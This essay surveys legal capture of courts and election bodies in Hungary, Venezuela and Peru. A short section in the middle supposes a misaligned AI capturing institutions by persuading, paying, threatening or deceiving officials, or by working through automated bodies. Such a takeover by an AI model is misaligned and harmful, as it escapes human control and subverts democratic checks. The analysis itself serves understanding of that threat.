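# Democratic backsliding by legal means, and whether an AI could capture institutions the same way

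## What democratic backsliding by legal means is

Democratic backsliding is the weakening of a democracy's checks and fair elections by those who govern it. Most of the leaders responsible were elected, and since the Cold War they have relied less on soldiers and more on statutes, constitutional amendments and appointments. Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela are the standard examples. Both changed the membership and rules of oversight institutions such as courts, election authorities and media regulators, which then stopped acting independently of the government. This is called legal capture, where one actor gains control of an institution through formally valid steps while the institution keeps its name and powers.

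Nancy Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) gives a widely cited definition of backsliding as the "state-led debilitation or elimination of the political institutions sustaining an existing democracy". She admits that this is very broad, since it includes a general overthrowing a president, so she split the term into six varieties. Three have declined since the Cold War (open-ended coups, coups by elected leaders against their own constitutions, and blatant fraud on election day), and three persist or are growing. Two of the growing varieties use legal means. Executive aggrandizement occurs when elected executives weaken the checks on them one by one, and its defining feature is that each change is either put to some kind of vote or decreed by a freely elected official. Strategic election manipulation biases the contest long before polling day, through the rules on candidates, voter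 registration or media access, and rarely involves an obvious breach of law. Many later writers use "backsliding" only for these two varieties and exclude coups.

### The use, abuse and non-use of law

In *Autocratic Legalism in Venezuela*, Javier Corrales (2015) named the method "autocratic legalism" and described it as the use, abuse and non-use of law in the service of the executive.

Use of the law means passing laws that give the executive new powers. Corrales lists ten Venezuelan examples, including the enabling laws that let the president rule by decree and a 2000 telecommunications law that let the government suspend a broadcaster's concession if doing so was convenient for the national interest. These laws often combined the damaging clause with others that benefited citizens or local groups, who then backed the law, at least at first. Abuse means applying the law unevenly. For instance,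 the government fined critical newspapers but forgave the fines of those that changed their editorial line. Non-use means leaving the law unenforced, which Corrales says amounts to illegality. The electoral council let the ruling party exceed its spending and airtime limits. Corrales counted more than 45 types of irregularity over sixteen elections.

The phrase "by legal means" slightly overstates how lawful the process is. A good part of the Venezuelan method was lawbreaking that nobody punished. But the lawbreaking depended on the legal part of the method, because a ruling party can safely ignore a spending limit only when the election authority and the courts already side with it.

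In *Autocratic Legalism* (2018), Kim Lane Scheppele extends Corrales's phrase to a pattern she saw in countries including Russia, Turkey, Ecuador and Poland. A leader wins an election, then combines that mandate with constitutional and legal change to serve an illiberal agenda. Scheppele defines liberalism as a commitment to the dignity and liberty of individuals and to government by accountable, self-limiting power, and says it has left-wing and right-wing versions. She puts more emphasis than Corrales on the deliberate writing of new law. The first sign she looks for is a concerted and sustained attack on the institutions whose job is to check the leader.

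In *The Diseases of Constitutional Democracy* (2023), Scheppele thought she might have put too much emphasis on new law five years earlier. She conceded that some leaders need little of it because the law they inherit already has enough weak points. Fabio de Sa e Silva's *Autocratic Legalism 2.0* (2023) drew a similar conclusion from studies of Brazil, India and South Africa, where leaders had used decrees, executive orders and gaps in existing rules. One reason to use these methods is that a leader may have to win over fewer people. Amending a constitution or filling a protected post usually requires a supermajority of legislative votes (often two thirds), while a decree may need only one signature.

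Legal scholars use two related terms. David Landau's "abusive constitutionalism" means amending or replacing a constitution to make a state less democratic. Ozan Varol's "stealth authoritarianism" means using ordinary legal devices that respectable democracies also have, such as libel suits, for anti-democratic ends.

### Coups, corruption and constitutional reform

A military coup is fairly easy to distinguish from executive aggrandizement, because a coup is illegal and removes the sitting executive, while under aggrandizement the executive stays in office and the change comes more slowly.

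Ordinary corruption differs from capturing institutions, though leaders who capture institutions often bribe people too. An official who takes a bribe for a road contract wants money and secrecy. He leaves election law and the courts unchanged, so voters or prosecutors can still remove him once they find out. Corruption becomes part of capture when the payment buys a vote, a ruling or an editorial line that keeps the payer in power.

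The main difficulty is telling backsliding from legitimate constitutional reform, which uses the same legal instruments. Established democracies routinely rewrite their election and media laws, as Bermeo notes, and doing so is not antidemocratic in itself. A list of forbidden clauses would not help much, because constitutional democracies legitimately differ a great deal. Scheppele argues that the danger lies in certain combinations of rules, each of which may look respectable alone.

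A better test is what the next majority will be able to do. Entrenchment means making rules or appointments hard for a later majority to change. Every constitution entrenches something, ideally the conditions of fair competition. Reform gradually becomes capture when the winners of one election entrench their own people and advantages, so that they are unlikely to lose the next one, or would lose little if they did.

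### Hungary, Venezuela and Peru

In 2010 Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its Christian Democratic ally took 68 percent of the seats in Hungary's parliament with 53 percent of the vote. The constitution could be amended by one two-thirds vote of a single chamber, so this election gave them the power to rewrite it. When Orbán had governed before, from 1998 to 2002, his coalition partners had declined to support his more radical plans, but now he didn't need such partners. Scheppele describes how the government passed a new constitution in 2011 with only its own side's support, enacted thousands of pages of new law, and put loyalists in the judiciary and the other independent bodies, though it took three years to capture the constitutional court. Fidesz won again in 2014 under election rules it had written. *Democracy Report 2026*, the V-Dem Institute's yearly survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues,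 2026), rates Hungary a liberal democracy at the start of this period and an "electoral autocracy" since 2018, meaning a regime with multiparty elections but without the freedoms that would make them fair. In 2026, after a parliamentary election in April and a constitutional amendment, entrenched appointees lost their posts.

Chávez won Venezuela's presidency in 1998 as an outsider to the two established parties, and his movement had little hold on the other branches of government. In 1999 he bypassed them by calling a constituent assembly, and he designed its election rules so that 60 percent of the vote yielded 95 percent of the seats. The assembly's constitution abolished the Senate and strengthened the president. According to Corrales, the legislature gave Chávez decree powers four times, and the government packed the courts in 2004. Chávez won elections comfortably, with 63 percent of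 the vote in 2006 and 55 percent in 2012. Nicolás Maduro, who succeeded him on his death in 2013, won by 1.5 points. Maduro had the same legal powers but far less electoral support, and he used those powers more aggressively, with the authorities detaining more than 3,100 people during the protests of early 2014. The opposition still won a supermajority in the legislature at the end of 2015, but this did not restore democracy. Ten years later, Nord and colleagues placed Venezuela among the lowest-scoring countries in the world.

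Peru has had two episodes. Alberto Fujimori won the presidency in 1990 without a majority in Congress, and in April 1992 he closed Congress with the army's backing. A newly elected constituent congress wrote a constitution, voters approved it by referendum in 1993, and Fujimori won re-election in 1995 and governed until his fall in 2000. The second episode began in 2021 and has had no dominant president. Nord and colleagues counted seven presidents between 2021 and March 2026, only one of whom voters had directly elected as president. Freedom of association and expression have suffered, though the country still counted as an electoral democracy at the end of 2025. Nord and colleagues treat Peru as an exception to the usual pattern of executive aggrandizement, and point to the argument that the legislature has done the damage. If that argument is right, a stable group in a legislature can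 weaken a country's checks on power without holding the presidency.

### Two hard cases

Bermeo classifies Peru's events of 1992 as an executive coup, in which a freely elected leader suspends the constitution outright. That is surely right, because Peruvian law gave the president no power to shut Congress with troops. But the later steps look more like executive aggrandizement, which Bermeo associates with newly elected constituent assemblies and referendums. Each step after April 1992, taken alone, would pass a formal test of legality, but the legislators who might have blocked it had already been removed.

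In 2007 President Rafael Correa of Ecuador asked voters whether to elect a constituent assembly, and 82 percent agreed. The assembly sent the sitting Congress into permanent recess and took over its work. Fujimori had achieved much the same result against Peru's Congress, but he was short of votes there and used the army. Peru is best described as a mixed case, in which a coup at the decisive moment was followed by legal steps that made its results last.

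Franklin D. Roosevelt's 1937 plan to enlarge the US Supreme Court poses the reverse problem. It was lawful throughout, since Congress can set the size of the Court by statute. The Court had repeatedly rejected parts of his New Deal, the economic programme on which he had won office. He asked Congress to add one justice for every sitting justice over seventy, and presented this as relief for an ageing Court. Congress did not pass the plan. Scheppele takes the parallel with Orbán, and with Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey, seriously. All three men offered a respectable reason for a change that would give them a friendlier court. In her view, Roosevelt failed because the American system gives opponents more ways to block a measure, including the Senate filibuster.

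Roosevelt's plan to enlarge the Supreme Court was not backsliding by Bermeo's definition, because the Court survived intact. By that standard, however, no failed attempt would be backsliding. Scheppele explicitly declines to let success or failure decide who counts as a legalistic autocrat, and looks instead for the ambition to monopolize power. Roosevelt's plan concerned one institution and left the election rules, the press and the opposition alone, whereas Orbán targeted the courts, the media, the prosecutor's office and the election commission within a single term. A single measure is therefore poor evidence of that ambition. The same bill to enlarge a court can be rough politics in one country and the first step in a takeover in another, and an observer may have to wait for the next few measures to know which.

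### Mandates and political taste

Prejudice can easily sway observers who have to guess at a leader's ambitions while they wait to see what happens. A sceptic can fairly say that scholars call a change "backsliding" when they dislike the leader and "reform" when they like him. Scheppele's definition is especially open to this charge because it includes liberalism, a contested value. The term can also become too vague. IFES's *Defining Key Concepts*, a guide for practitioners, warns that using it for any deterioration lumps together cases with very different styles, origins and intentions. The usual list of cases includes Chávez and Correa on the left as well as Orbán on the right, which is some reassurance about bias but does not show that scholars apply the same threshold to both sides.

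The leaders defend themselves by saying that they won elections and followed the rules. Much of this is true. Correa averaged almost 56 percent of the vote over three elections, and 64 percent of voters approved his constitution. When the European Union objected to Poland's judicial reforms, the Polish government replied that it had borrowed them from another member state. Some of the institutions the leaders targeted were also unpopular. Bermeo reports that even critics of Erdoğan saw "a democratizing edge" in measures that broke the hold of old military and civilian elites. She points out that Correa's three elected predecessors had all lost office early, amid protests and hostile decisions by legislators and judges, so he had reason to want the legislature and courts weakened. She also allows that backsliding can sometimes be intended to deepen democracy.

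Scheppele accepts that winning an election gives a leader a mandate to govern until the next one, but denies that it entitles him to disable the means by which later majorities could choose somebody else. Those means include independent courts and a plural press as well as the vote itself. Scheppele argued in 2023 that leaders become autocratic by refusing all checks and rotation of power, not by making majoritarian claims. This is a good test, and less subjective than judging whether a leader's agenda is illiberal. Its weakness is that a leader's refusal to leave becomes clear only when he loses, and by then he may control the people who count the votes and hear the complaints.

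### How common it is

Nord and colleagues found that 44 countries, with 41 percent of the world's population, were "autocratizing" in 2025, while 18 were moving the other way. They use the word for a decline in democracy from any starting point. Twenty-eight of the 44 were democracies when the decline began, and democracy has since broken down in 15 of those. A country is counted when small yearly falls on an index of electoral democracy, which runs from 0 to 1, add up to more than 0.1. The count is not limited to legal capture, and includes Burkina Faso and Myanmar, where soldiers seized power. The scores also depend heavily on expert judgement, and Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, suggest that expert bias may explain the trend. They looked at more objective indicators, such as how well incumbents do in elections, and found little evidence of global decline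 over the preceding decade. Our World in Data (2022) reviewed the leading measures and concluded that the decline is substantial, but that its extent is uncertain and limited.

Little and Meng also consider the explanation that leaders have turned to subtler methods. Legal capture is one such method, so it could spread while the objective indicators stayed flat, but evidence of its spread would then have to come from the expert judgements they distrust. They do not rule out such a decline, but say that existing evidence does not justify claiming it. Edgell, Medzihorsky and colleagues, in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, reply that every measurement project has to balance coverage of the concept against the potential for bias. The dispute casts less doubt on individual cases than on the global trend, because facts such as Hungary's governing side writing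 a constitution alone can be established without a panel of experts.

### The question about AI

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. If lasting control of a court, an election authority or a regulator would help such an AI reach its goals, which of the steps that Orbán, Chávez and Fujimori took could it reproduce?

An AI might capture an institution through its human officials, by advising, persuading, paying or threatening them. At the extreme, an official becomes a figurehead, who holds the office while the AI makes the decisions. An AI might also work through automated institutions, which are public bodies where software makes the decisions, formally or in practice. There it might not need to win over an official for each decision.

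The human leaders all had a constituency of voters and insiders whose support or cooperation they needed. Insiders are the legislators, appointees, officials, business allies and security forces who carry out a ruler's decisions, such as the soldiers who closed Peru's Congress and the Hungarian deputies who voted for the new constitution. An AI that worked through officials would have to find willing insiders or deceive them. It might need fewer of them inside an automated institution, though somebody would still have to obey the software's decisions.

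## How courts were brought under control

A court that can annul statutes and decrees can stop most of what a leader wants to do by legal means, so courts were among the first targets. In Hungary, these were the Constitutional Court, which decides whether statutes comply with the constitution, and the Supreme Court (called the Kúria since 2012), which is the last court of appeal in ordinary cases. Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal of Justice does both jobs through specialised chambers. Peru, like Hungary, has a separate constitutional court, the Constitutional Tribunal.

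Governments in these countries changed who nominated judges, added seats to courts, narrowed what they could review, forced judges into retirement, and punished judges who ruled or spoke against the government. Some of these steps required a two-thirds vote of parliament, while others required only a simple majority or an administrator's decision.

### Changing who nominates judges

Before 2010, a Hungarian party needed its rivals' support to put a judge on the Constitutional Court. A parliamentary committee chose the candidates. A new judge needed the support of a majority of the parties in parliament and then the votes of two thirds of MPs (Halmai 2018). Fidesz and its ally changed the make-up of that committee as one of their first acts in office, according to *The Constitutional Court*, on the blog The Orange Files. Kosař and Šipulová (2017), in *The Strasbourg Court Meets Abusive Constitutionalism*,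 describe the result as a switch from nomination by consensus to nomination by the governing majority.

The government did this by amending the constitution, which its two-thirds majority let it do alone. The rule that two thirds of parliament must elect each judge stayed in place, but it could not constrain a government that held two thirds of the seats itself. Although that rule looks stronger on paper, only the old committee rule could restrain a party that had won a landslide, because it counted parties instead of seats.

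The government created a National Judicial Office for the ordinary courts, and its president took over much of the power to select judges. Parliament elected Tünde Handó, an old friend of Orbán's and the wife of a founder of Fidesz, to the post for nine years. The official purpose was to separate judging from court management, which the president of the Supreme Court had until then combined. Kosař and Šipulová think this might have been a step forward under different leadership. Vincze (2023) argues in *Schrödinger's Judiciary* that, across the Hungarian courts, the formal rules look like harmless technicalities and become useful to politicians only when trusted people run the courts and the judicial office.

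### Adding seats

The governing majority also enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 to 15 members and lengthened their terms from nine years to twelve. Several judges were already close to retirement, and Kosař and Šipulová calculate that the changes together let Orbán choose more than half the court. The changes again required only a two-thirds vote in parliament.

Orbán could plausibly justify adding judges to the court by pointing to a heavier workload. Scheppele notes that he gave the court jurisdiction at the same time over complaints from individuals who believed the state had violated their rights, which would bring many minor cases. Erdoğan had combined the same two changes in Turkey a year earlier. In both countries, critics found it hard to tell whether the government was packing the court or helping it.

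Chávez managed with fewer votes. He needed a loyal majority of legislators and 17 lawyers willing to become justices. The constituent assembly of 1999 had already dismissed and replaced most of the Supreme Court. Corrales (2023) recounts in *Venezuela's Autocratization, 1999-2021* that Chávez's party in the legislature expanded the Supreme Tribunal from 20 seats to 32 in 2004. It then appointed 17 justices to fill the 12 new seats and five existing vacancies. This gave the new justices a majority, so the government no longer needed the support of any earlier justice. A new law also let the legislature remove justices by a simple majority, which Corrales says defied the constitution that Chávez's own movement had written five years earlier.

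Adding seats also benefits the government because no judge loses a job, so nobody has an obvious personal grievance to take to an international court. People affected by two other Hungarian measures did have such a grievance, and they won their cases.

### Forcing retirements

Hungarian judges could once serve until they were 70. On 4 April 2011, a few days before the final vote on the new constitution, the Fidesz deputy János Lázár proposed tying their retirement to the general pension age, which was then 62. Parliament approved the proposal a week later. Judges already 62 when the constitution took effect in January 2012 had to leave by the end of June, and those who turned 62 later that year by the end of December.

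András Baka, then president of the Supreme Court, wrote to Orbán on the morning of the vote and called the proposal humiliating and professionally unjustifiable. He and other senior judges then said publicly that the retirement age was being put in the constitution to stop anyone from challenging it before the Constitutional Court. The European Court of Human Rights quotes their explanation in *Case of Baka v. Hungary* (2016).

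The measure removed about a tenth of the country's judges. Baka and his colleagues expected 274 to go, and Kosař and Šipulová give a total of 277 out of 2,996. Because judges in a career judiciary rise with age, the losses were concentrated in senior posts, including 20 of the 74 seats on the Supreme Court and several presidencies of lower courts. Parliament created these vacancies with one vote, which let Handó, a loyal administrator, appoint more than 250 successors.

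Two courts ruled against the scheme within the year. In July 2012 the Constitutional Court, which the government had not yet fully captured, annulled the relevant parts of the statute after the ombudsman petitioned it. It held that parliament could lower the age limit only gradually, because a sudden change violated the principle that judges are irremovable.

In November the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, reached a similar result on different grounds in *European Commission v Hungary* (2012, case C-286/12). The European Commission had sued under a directive on equal treatment at work, so the case was formally about age discrimination and did not address judicial independence. Hungary said the measure was meant to make retirement ages uniform across the public sector and to open careers to young lawyers. The Court accepted both aims as legitimate but found the measure disproportionate.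 Hungary had cut the judges' retirement age by eight years almost at once, while it was raising the general pension age by three years over eight years. Young lawyers would also benefit only briefly, because eight age groups would leave in 2012 and only one in 2013.

In the Hungarian Government's *Prime Minister's comments regarding the Luxembourg Court of Justice's decision*, Orbán replied that the Court had ruled on a provision that no longer existed. The Luxembourg judges had already considered that argument. They had to assess the law as it stood on 7 April 2012, when the Commission's deadline for compliance expired. They also noted that the ruling by Hungary's Constitutional Court had left the individual dismissals in force. Judges who wanted to return each had to sue to annul their own dismissal, and Hungary conceded at the hearing that such a case might fail.

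In 2013 parliament passed a new law to lower the retirement age in stages to 65 by 2023. Judges who had already left could choose between a stand-by post, a return to ordinary judging with back pay, and compensation of one year's salary. But former court presidents and heads of division could return to their old positions only if nobody had filled them. Kosař and Šipulová report that very few judges returned. The European Commission (2013) closed its case that November, after Hungary had dealt with the discrimination. The government kept nearly all the appointments that the discrimination had made possible.

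### Cutting jurisdiction

In October 2010 Hungary's Constitutional Court annulled a retroactive 98 percent tax on large severance payments in the public sector. Parliament responded the next month by amending the constitution so that the court could review budget and tax laws only on a few grounds, such as the right to life and human dignity. The new constitution kept the restriction for as long as public debt exceeded half of national income.

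The government cut the court's powers further in 2013, after the court had struck down most of the disputed transitional provisions that accompanied the new constitution. Kosař and Šipulová describe how the coalition then passed the Fourth Amendment, which wrote most of these provisions into the constitution itself. The amendment also barred the court from reviewing constitutional amendments and declared that its case law on the old constitution did not apply to the new one.

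Amending the constitution to cut a court's powers works even against hostile judges, provided they obey the amendment. But the government needs two thirds of parliament every time. A leader with a smaller majority has more reason to put friendly judges on the court and leave its powers alone. Chávez had friendly judges after 2004, so a tribunal with wide powers was useful to him.

### Disciplining judges

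A government may not need a legislative vote to punish individual judges. Many of Venezuela's lower-court judges had no tenure, and Corrales reports that they were often punished for rulings the government disliked. The body that administered the courts also fired three judges who had decided controversial cases against the government. Corrales cites a study that examined 45,474 rulings the Supreme Tribunal had issued since 2005 and found none against the government. The government presumably deserved to win many of those cases and had no stake in others, but an independent court would have ruled against it occasionally.

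Removing Baka was harder because his six-year term ran until June 2015 and could end early only on grounds listed in law. As head of the national council of judges, he also had to comment on bills about the courts, and he criticised several of the government's. In October 2011 a junior justice minister said on television that only the Supreme Court's name would change. The government had already assured the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, that it would not use the transition to unduly cut short anyone's term.

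On 3 November Baka told parliament that the planned powers of the National Judicial Office were unconstitutional. Between 19 and 23 November, governing-party deputies introduced amendments to end his mandate on 1 January 2012, and parliament adopted them by the end of the year. Kosař and Šipulová add that a new eligibility rule required the president of the Kúria to have served five years as a judge in Hungary. Baka had spent 17 years at the European Court of Human Rights but fewer than four as a judge in Hungary. The president of the republic nominated a successor, whom parliament elected by the required two-thirds majority. Baka stayed on as an ordinary judge.

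His deputy lost his position in the same way and complained to the Constitutional Court. In March 2013 the court, four of whose fifteen seats had been added in the previous three years, rejected the complaint by eight votes to seven. It held that the reorganisation of the courts justified his removal.

Baka took his case to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. According to Kosař and Šipulová's summary of the 2016 judgment, the Grand Chamber found that Hungary had violated two of his rights. It had denied him access to a court, because the decision to end his term was part of the constitution and no Hungarian judge could review it. It had also violated his freedom of expression. The Court inferred from the sequence of events that he had lost his post because of his criticism, and the government could not show convincingly that the reorganisation required his departure.

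The Strasbourg court gave its judgment on 23 June 2016, a year and a day after Baka's term would have ended anyway. By then another man was in the fifth year of a nine-year term in the post. Kosař and Šipulová point out that the court has very limited power to halt political change or protect the structure of a country's judiciary, so it depends on persuasion, and they think it persuaded badly. They argue that it should have distinguished losing a court presidency from losing a judgeship, and that it ignored the wide powers that make court presidencies in the region worth seizing. They are right that giving Baka his job back would have left an equally tempting post for the next majority. But, as they largely accept, a court hearing one man's complaint could hardly redesign the Hungarian judiciary.

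Baka returned to high office only after voters had removed Orbán. In August 2026 the new parliament elected him president of Hungary, a mainly ceremonial post, as RTVE reported in *El Parlamento de Hungría elige como presidente al exjefe del Supremo* (2026). By then the new majority was making constitutional judges retire under its own age limit of 70, according to taz's *Verfassungsreform in Ungarn*.

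### Fujimori's third term

Peru's 1993 constitution allowed a president one immediate re-election. Fujimori had used his in 1995, so he seemed to be serving his last term. In August 1996 his majority in Congress in effect amended the constitution by passing an ordinary statute. The "law of authentic interpretation", which was presented as only an explanation of the constitution, excluded terms that began before it was adopted from the limit. Fujimori's second term now counted as his first, so he could stand again in 2000.

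The Lima bar association challenged the law before the Constitutional Tribunal. The Tribunal had seven members, and its governing statute required six votes to strike down a law, so any two judges could block that. Two judges supported the law. In January 1997 three others, Manuel Aguirre Roca, Guillermo Rey Terry and Delia Revoredo, ruled that it was "inapplicable" to Fujimori. They argued that this narrower decision did not need six votes because it did not strike down the law.

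Congress accused the three of acting in the Tribunal's name without authority, and dismissed them on 28 May 1997. The voting rules made this much easier than winning the Tribunal over. Fujimori's party had the ordinary majority needed to dismiss a judge, but not the two thirds of Congress needed to elect one. The vacancies suited the party, so it had no need to agree on replacements with the opposition. Annulling a statute took six votes and only four judges remained, so nobody in Peru could get a statute annulled until late 2000, the same effect as if Congress had cut the Tribunal's jurisdiction.

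Fujimori's opponents then tried to bypass Congress and the Tribunal by collecting more than a million signatures for a referendum on the 1996 law. But another law from the same year required such a petition to win the support of 48 of the 120 members of Congress before it could go to the voters. In August 1998 the opposition fell just short of 48 votes, and the referendum never took place. Fujimori won the 2000 election but lost the presidency that November after a bribery scandal.

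Congress gave the three judges their seats back the same month, because the government that wanted them out had fallen. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled in their favour after their return, in January 2001, finding that Congress had denied them a fair hearing and effective judicial protection. The retired Hungarian judges and Baka, by contrast, won their cases while the government that had removed them was still in office.

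### What the captured courts did next

In Venezuela, the enlarged Supreme Tribunal soon proved useful to the government. In 2005 it appointed the members of the National Electoral Council, although, as Corrales notes, the constitution reserved the nominations for civil society and the legislature. It helped the government most after December 2015, when the opposition won 112 of the 167 seats in the National Assembly, the minimum for a two-thirds majority.

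In its last weeks, the outgoing legislature appointed 13 justices to the Tribunal. Days later the Tribunal's Electoral Chamber suspended the newly elected deputies from the state of Amazonas, including an Indigenous representative, over allegations of vote-buying. The opposition lost three seats and with them its supermajority. When the new Assembly swore the deputies in anyway, the Tribunal declared it in contempt and treated everything it passed as void. The Assembly kept meeting and passing laws, but other state bodies ignored them. Americas Quarterly's *Venezuela's Next Phase* (2024) calls the suspension arbitrary and the use of contempt against the Assembly unlawful. In March 2017 the Tribunal announced that it would exercise the Assembly's powers itself. It partly retreated within days, after protests, including one from the government's own attorney general.

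Maduro used the Tribunal again in 2024, when he asked the three judges of the Electoral Chamber to verify his disputed re-election. Americas Quarterly points out that the constitution gives this task to the electoral council.

In both Hungary and Venezuela, the government first gained control of appointments to the court, which then approved steps that an independent court might well have blocked. The Hungarian court annulled the retirement law in 2012, but in 2013 it upheld, by a single vote, the removal of Baka's deputy. Fujimori's party could not fill the Peruvian Tribunal alone, so it disabled the Tribunal. It then had to defend the third term in Congress, where a few defections in 1998 would have sent the question to the voters.

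Appointing judges also reduces the number of people whose support a leader must keep. Orbán needed two thirds of parliament to remake the Constitutional Court, but once appointed, its judges had twelve-year terms, longer than any one parliament. Maduro's party lost the legislature in 2015 and still got its way. It needed a few justices to keep ruling in its favour, and officials and soldiers to treat those rulings as binding.

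## How election rules and election authorities were changed

A government that controls the courts still has to win elections. Fidesz made this easier by rewriting the rules that turn votes into seats. In Venezuela, the government took control of the National Electoral Council, which registers candidates, runs the vote and announces the result.

### Hungary's 2011 electoral law

Hungary's governing majority passed a new electoral law in December 2011. It cut parliament from 386 seats to 199 and kept a mixed system, in which a voter chooses both a local candidate and a national party list. Single-member districts elect 106 members, and the lists supply the other 93. The share of members elected from districts rose from a little under half to slightly more than half.

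The law also abolished the second round of voting in the districts. Previously, if nobody won a majority, the district voted again, and opposition parties could unite behind one candidate between rounds. Now the candidate with the most votes in the single round wins, so a divided opposition can lose a district where most people voted against the government.

The least obvious change was "winner compensation". Before 2011, Hungary credited parties with the votes for their losing district candidates when it shared out the list seats, because those votes had elected nobody. The new law also credited the winner's party with every vote its candidate did not need to win.

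Suppose party A's candidate wins a district with 50,000 votes to party B's 30,000. B adds its 30,000 losing votes to its national list total. A's candidate needed only 30,001 votes to win, so A adds the other 19,999 to its own list total. B therefore gains 10,001 list votes on A, where under the old principle it would have gained 30,000. If A had won by 50,000 to 20,000, it would have added 29,999 votes to its list total, more than B's 20,000.

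The 93 list seats are then divided in proportion to these combined totals among parties with at least 5 percent of the list vote (more for joint lists). In 2026 a list seat took roughly 100,000 combined votes, judging by the quota for minority lists in the *Citizen Election Report* (2026) by Political Capital, a Budapest research institute, and five other Hungarian groups. Winning five districts like the first example would therefore give a party about one extra list seat on top of the five district seats.

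Real districts have more than two candidates, and the surplus is often smaller. In the 13th district of Pest county in 2026, the opposition party Tisza won 24,738 votes, Fidesz 20,253 and the far-right party Mi Hazánk 5,945, according to Magyar Jelen's *Had Fidesz passed Mi Hazánk's 2023 proposal*. Tisza took the seat and added its surplus of 4,484 votes to its list total, while Fidesz and Mi Hazánk added all their votes to theirs.

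### District boundaries

Parliament also had to redraw the whole map, because it had cut the number of districts from 176 to 106. It put the new boundaries in a law that only a two-thirds majority can change. The Venice Commission and ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, advised against this in 2012 because even routine updates would depend on a political decision. In their *Joint Opinion on the 2020 Amendments to the Electoral Legislation*, they noted that parliament had failed to make a legally required update in good time.

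In 2024 Fidesz, which again had a two-thirds majority, redrew more than a third of the districts. Budapest, where the opposition was strong, lost two of its 18 seats, and the surrounding county gained two. ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) accepts that people had moved and some redrawing was necessary, but criticises parliament for doing it without an independent body or an open procedure. On the new map, the number of voters still differed from the average by more than 10 percent in 20 of the 106 districts, and by 22 percent in one of them.

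### Three elections compared

| Election | Winner | Share of list vote | Seats | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 (old rules) | Fidesz and its ally | 53% | 263 of 386 | 68% |
| 2014 | Fidesz and its ally | about 45% | 133 of 199 | 67% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53.2% | 141 of 199 | 71% |

Early reports, including PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026), gave Tisza 138 seats. The total rose to 141 after officials counted postal ballots, embassy votes and votes cast away from home, according to Reuters' *Magyar's parliamentary majority in Hungary increases after final count* (2026). Three districts changed hands at that stage.

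The old rules already favoured the winner heavily, as the 2010 result shows. The new law helped Fidesz most in 2014, when it lost about eight points of vote share but kept two thirds of the seats. Its opponents were partly responsible, because they had split between a left-wing alliance and the far-right party Jobbik, but under the old rules they could have tried to combine for a second round. Fidesz won exactly the 133 seats needed for a two-thirds majority. Without the surplus votes of its winning candidates, it probably could not have amended the constitution alone.

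In 2026 the same rules benefited Tisza, a new party led by Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider. Tisza won 96 of the 106 districts, as many as Fidesz had won in 2014. If all 199 seats had been divided in proportion to the list votes of the three parties that passed the threshold, Tisza would have had about 109, a majority but 24 seats short of two thirds. Fidesz's rules thus gave Tisza the power to rewrite the constitution, and Tisza soon used that power against Fidesz's entrenched appointees.

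Most of this bonus came from the districts. Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026) cites a finding by Political Capital that Tisza would comfortably have reached two thirds without winner compensation. On the lists, compensation as a whole helped Fidesz. Under Hungary's seat formula, list votes alone would have given Tisza 51 list seats, Fidesz 37 and Mi Hazánk five. Instead, Tisza won 45 and Fidesz 42, because Fidesz had lost 96 districts and received credit for its votes in all of them. Political Capital presents this three-seat gap, despite Tisza's lead of 928,000 list votes, as a sign that the system favoured Fidesz. That is a little misleading, because any party beaten so badly in the districts would have received similar credit.

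In *Who Does the Mixed Electoral System Benefit?*, Horváth and Tanács-Mandák find that the 2011 changes included both rules that favour whichever party is largest and rules that favour one particular party. Single-round districts and winner compensation favour the largest party, so they help the party that wrote them only while it remains the largest, as Fidesz did in 2014, 2018 and 2022. They also gave its opponents a strong reason to stop competing with one another. By 2026 several small parties had withdrawn to avoid taking votes from Tisza, and only five parties ran national lists, the fewest since 1990.

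The postal vote is a better example of a rule that suited Fidesz in particular. Citizens with no address in Hungary, most of whom live in Romania and Serbia, can vote for a party list by post. Other people may collect and deliver their ballots, and Political Capital reports that groups close to Fidesz did so while canvassing for the party. Hungarians who live abroad but keep an address at home have to vote in person at an embassy or consulate. ODIHR considers this unequal, although the European Court of Human Rights accepted in 2015 that states may treat the two groups differently. Fidesz won 84 percent of the postal vote in 2026. This gave the party one extra list seat, which could matter in a close election but did not change the result that year.

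The district map also failed to keep Fidesz in power. A map drawn to favour a party usually spreads its supporters over many districts that it expects to win by modest margins, so if its support falls far enough, it loses many of them at once. Tisza was also strong in the countryside, unlike the Budapest-centred opposition that Fidesz was used to beating.

### Hungary's election commission

Fidesz also had a good deal of influence over the election authority. Parliament elects seven members of the National Election Commission to nine-year terms by a two-thirds vote, and the parties in parliament appoint others (eight in 2026). A 2022 amendment took the vote away from members appointed by parties without a parliamentary group. Tisza, the government's main rival, had no such group before the election, so any member it sent to the commission could speak but not vote.

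ODIHR found that the elected members and those appointed by Fidesz and its ally regularly voted as a bloc. The commission refused on technical grounds to consider half of the complaints it received before the election, and its decisions on the rest mostly favoured the ruling party.

Commissions in 10,047 polling stations counted the votes, and contesting parties could appoint members to them. Observers from ODIHR and its partner organisations gave positive assessments of virtually every count they watched. Orbán conceded defeat that night. His party's influence over the national commission had helped it in campaign disputes, but the commission did not announce a false result.

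### Filling Venezuela's electoral council

Venezuela's 1999 constitution was meant to keep the National Electoral Council out of one party's hands. The National Assembly was to elect the council's five members by a two-thirds vote, from candidates put forward by civil society, university law faculties and a separate branch of government that includes the ombudsman. In 2003 Chávez's side had a majority in the Assembly but not two thirds, and the parties could not agree. The Constitutional Chamber of the Supreme Tribunal declared that the Assembly had failed in its duty and appointed all five members.

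There was a reasonable case for the Tribunal's appointments, since the opposition wanted a referendum on removing Chávez and the country needed an electoral authority to hold it. The new council included members acceptable to the opposition, though the government's side usually had three of the five votes. But the appointments set a precedent. The Tribunal filled seats on the council again in 2005, 2014 and 2020, and after 2004 it was itself packed with government supporters. The two-thirds rule was supposed to force the government to bargain with its opponents, but once the Tribunal could step in after a deadlock, the government did better by refusing.

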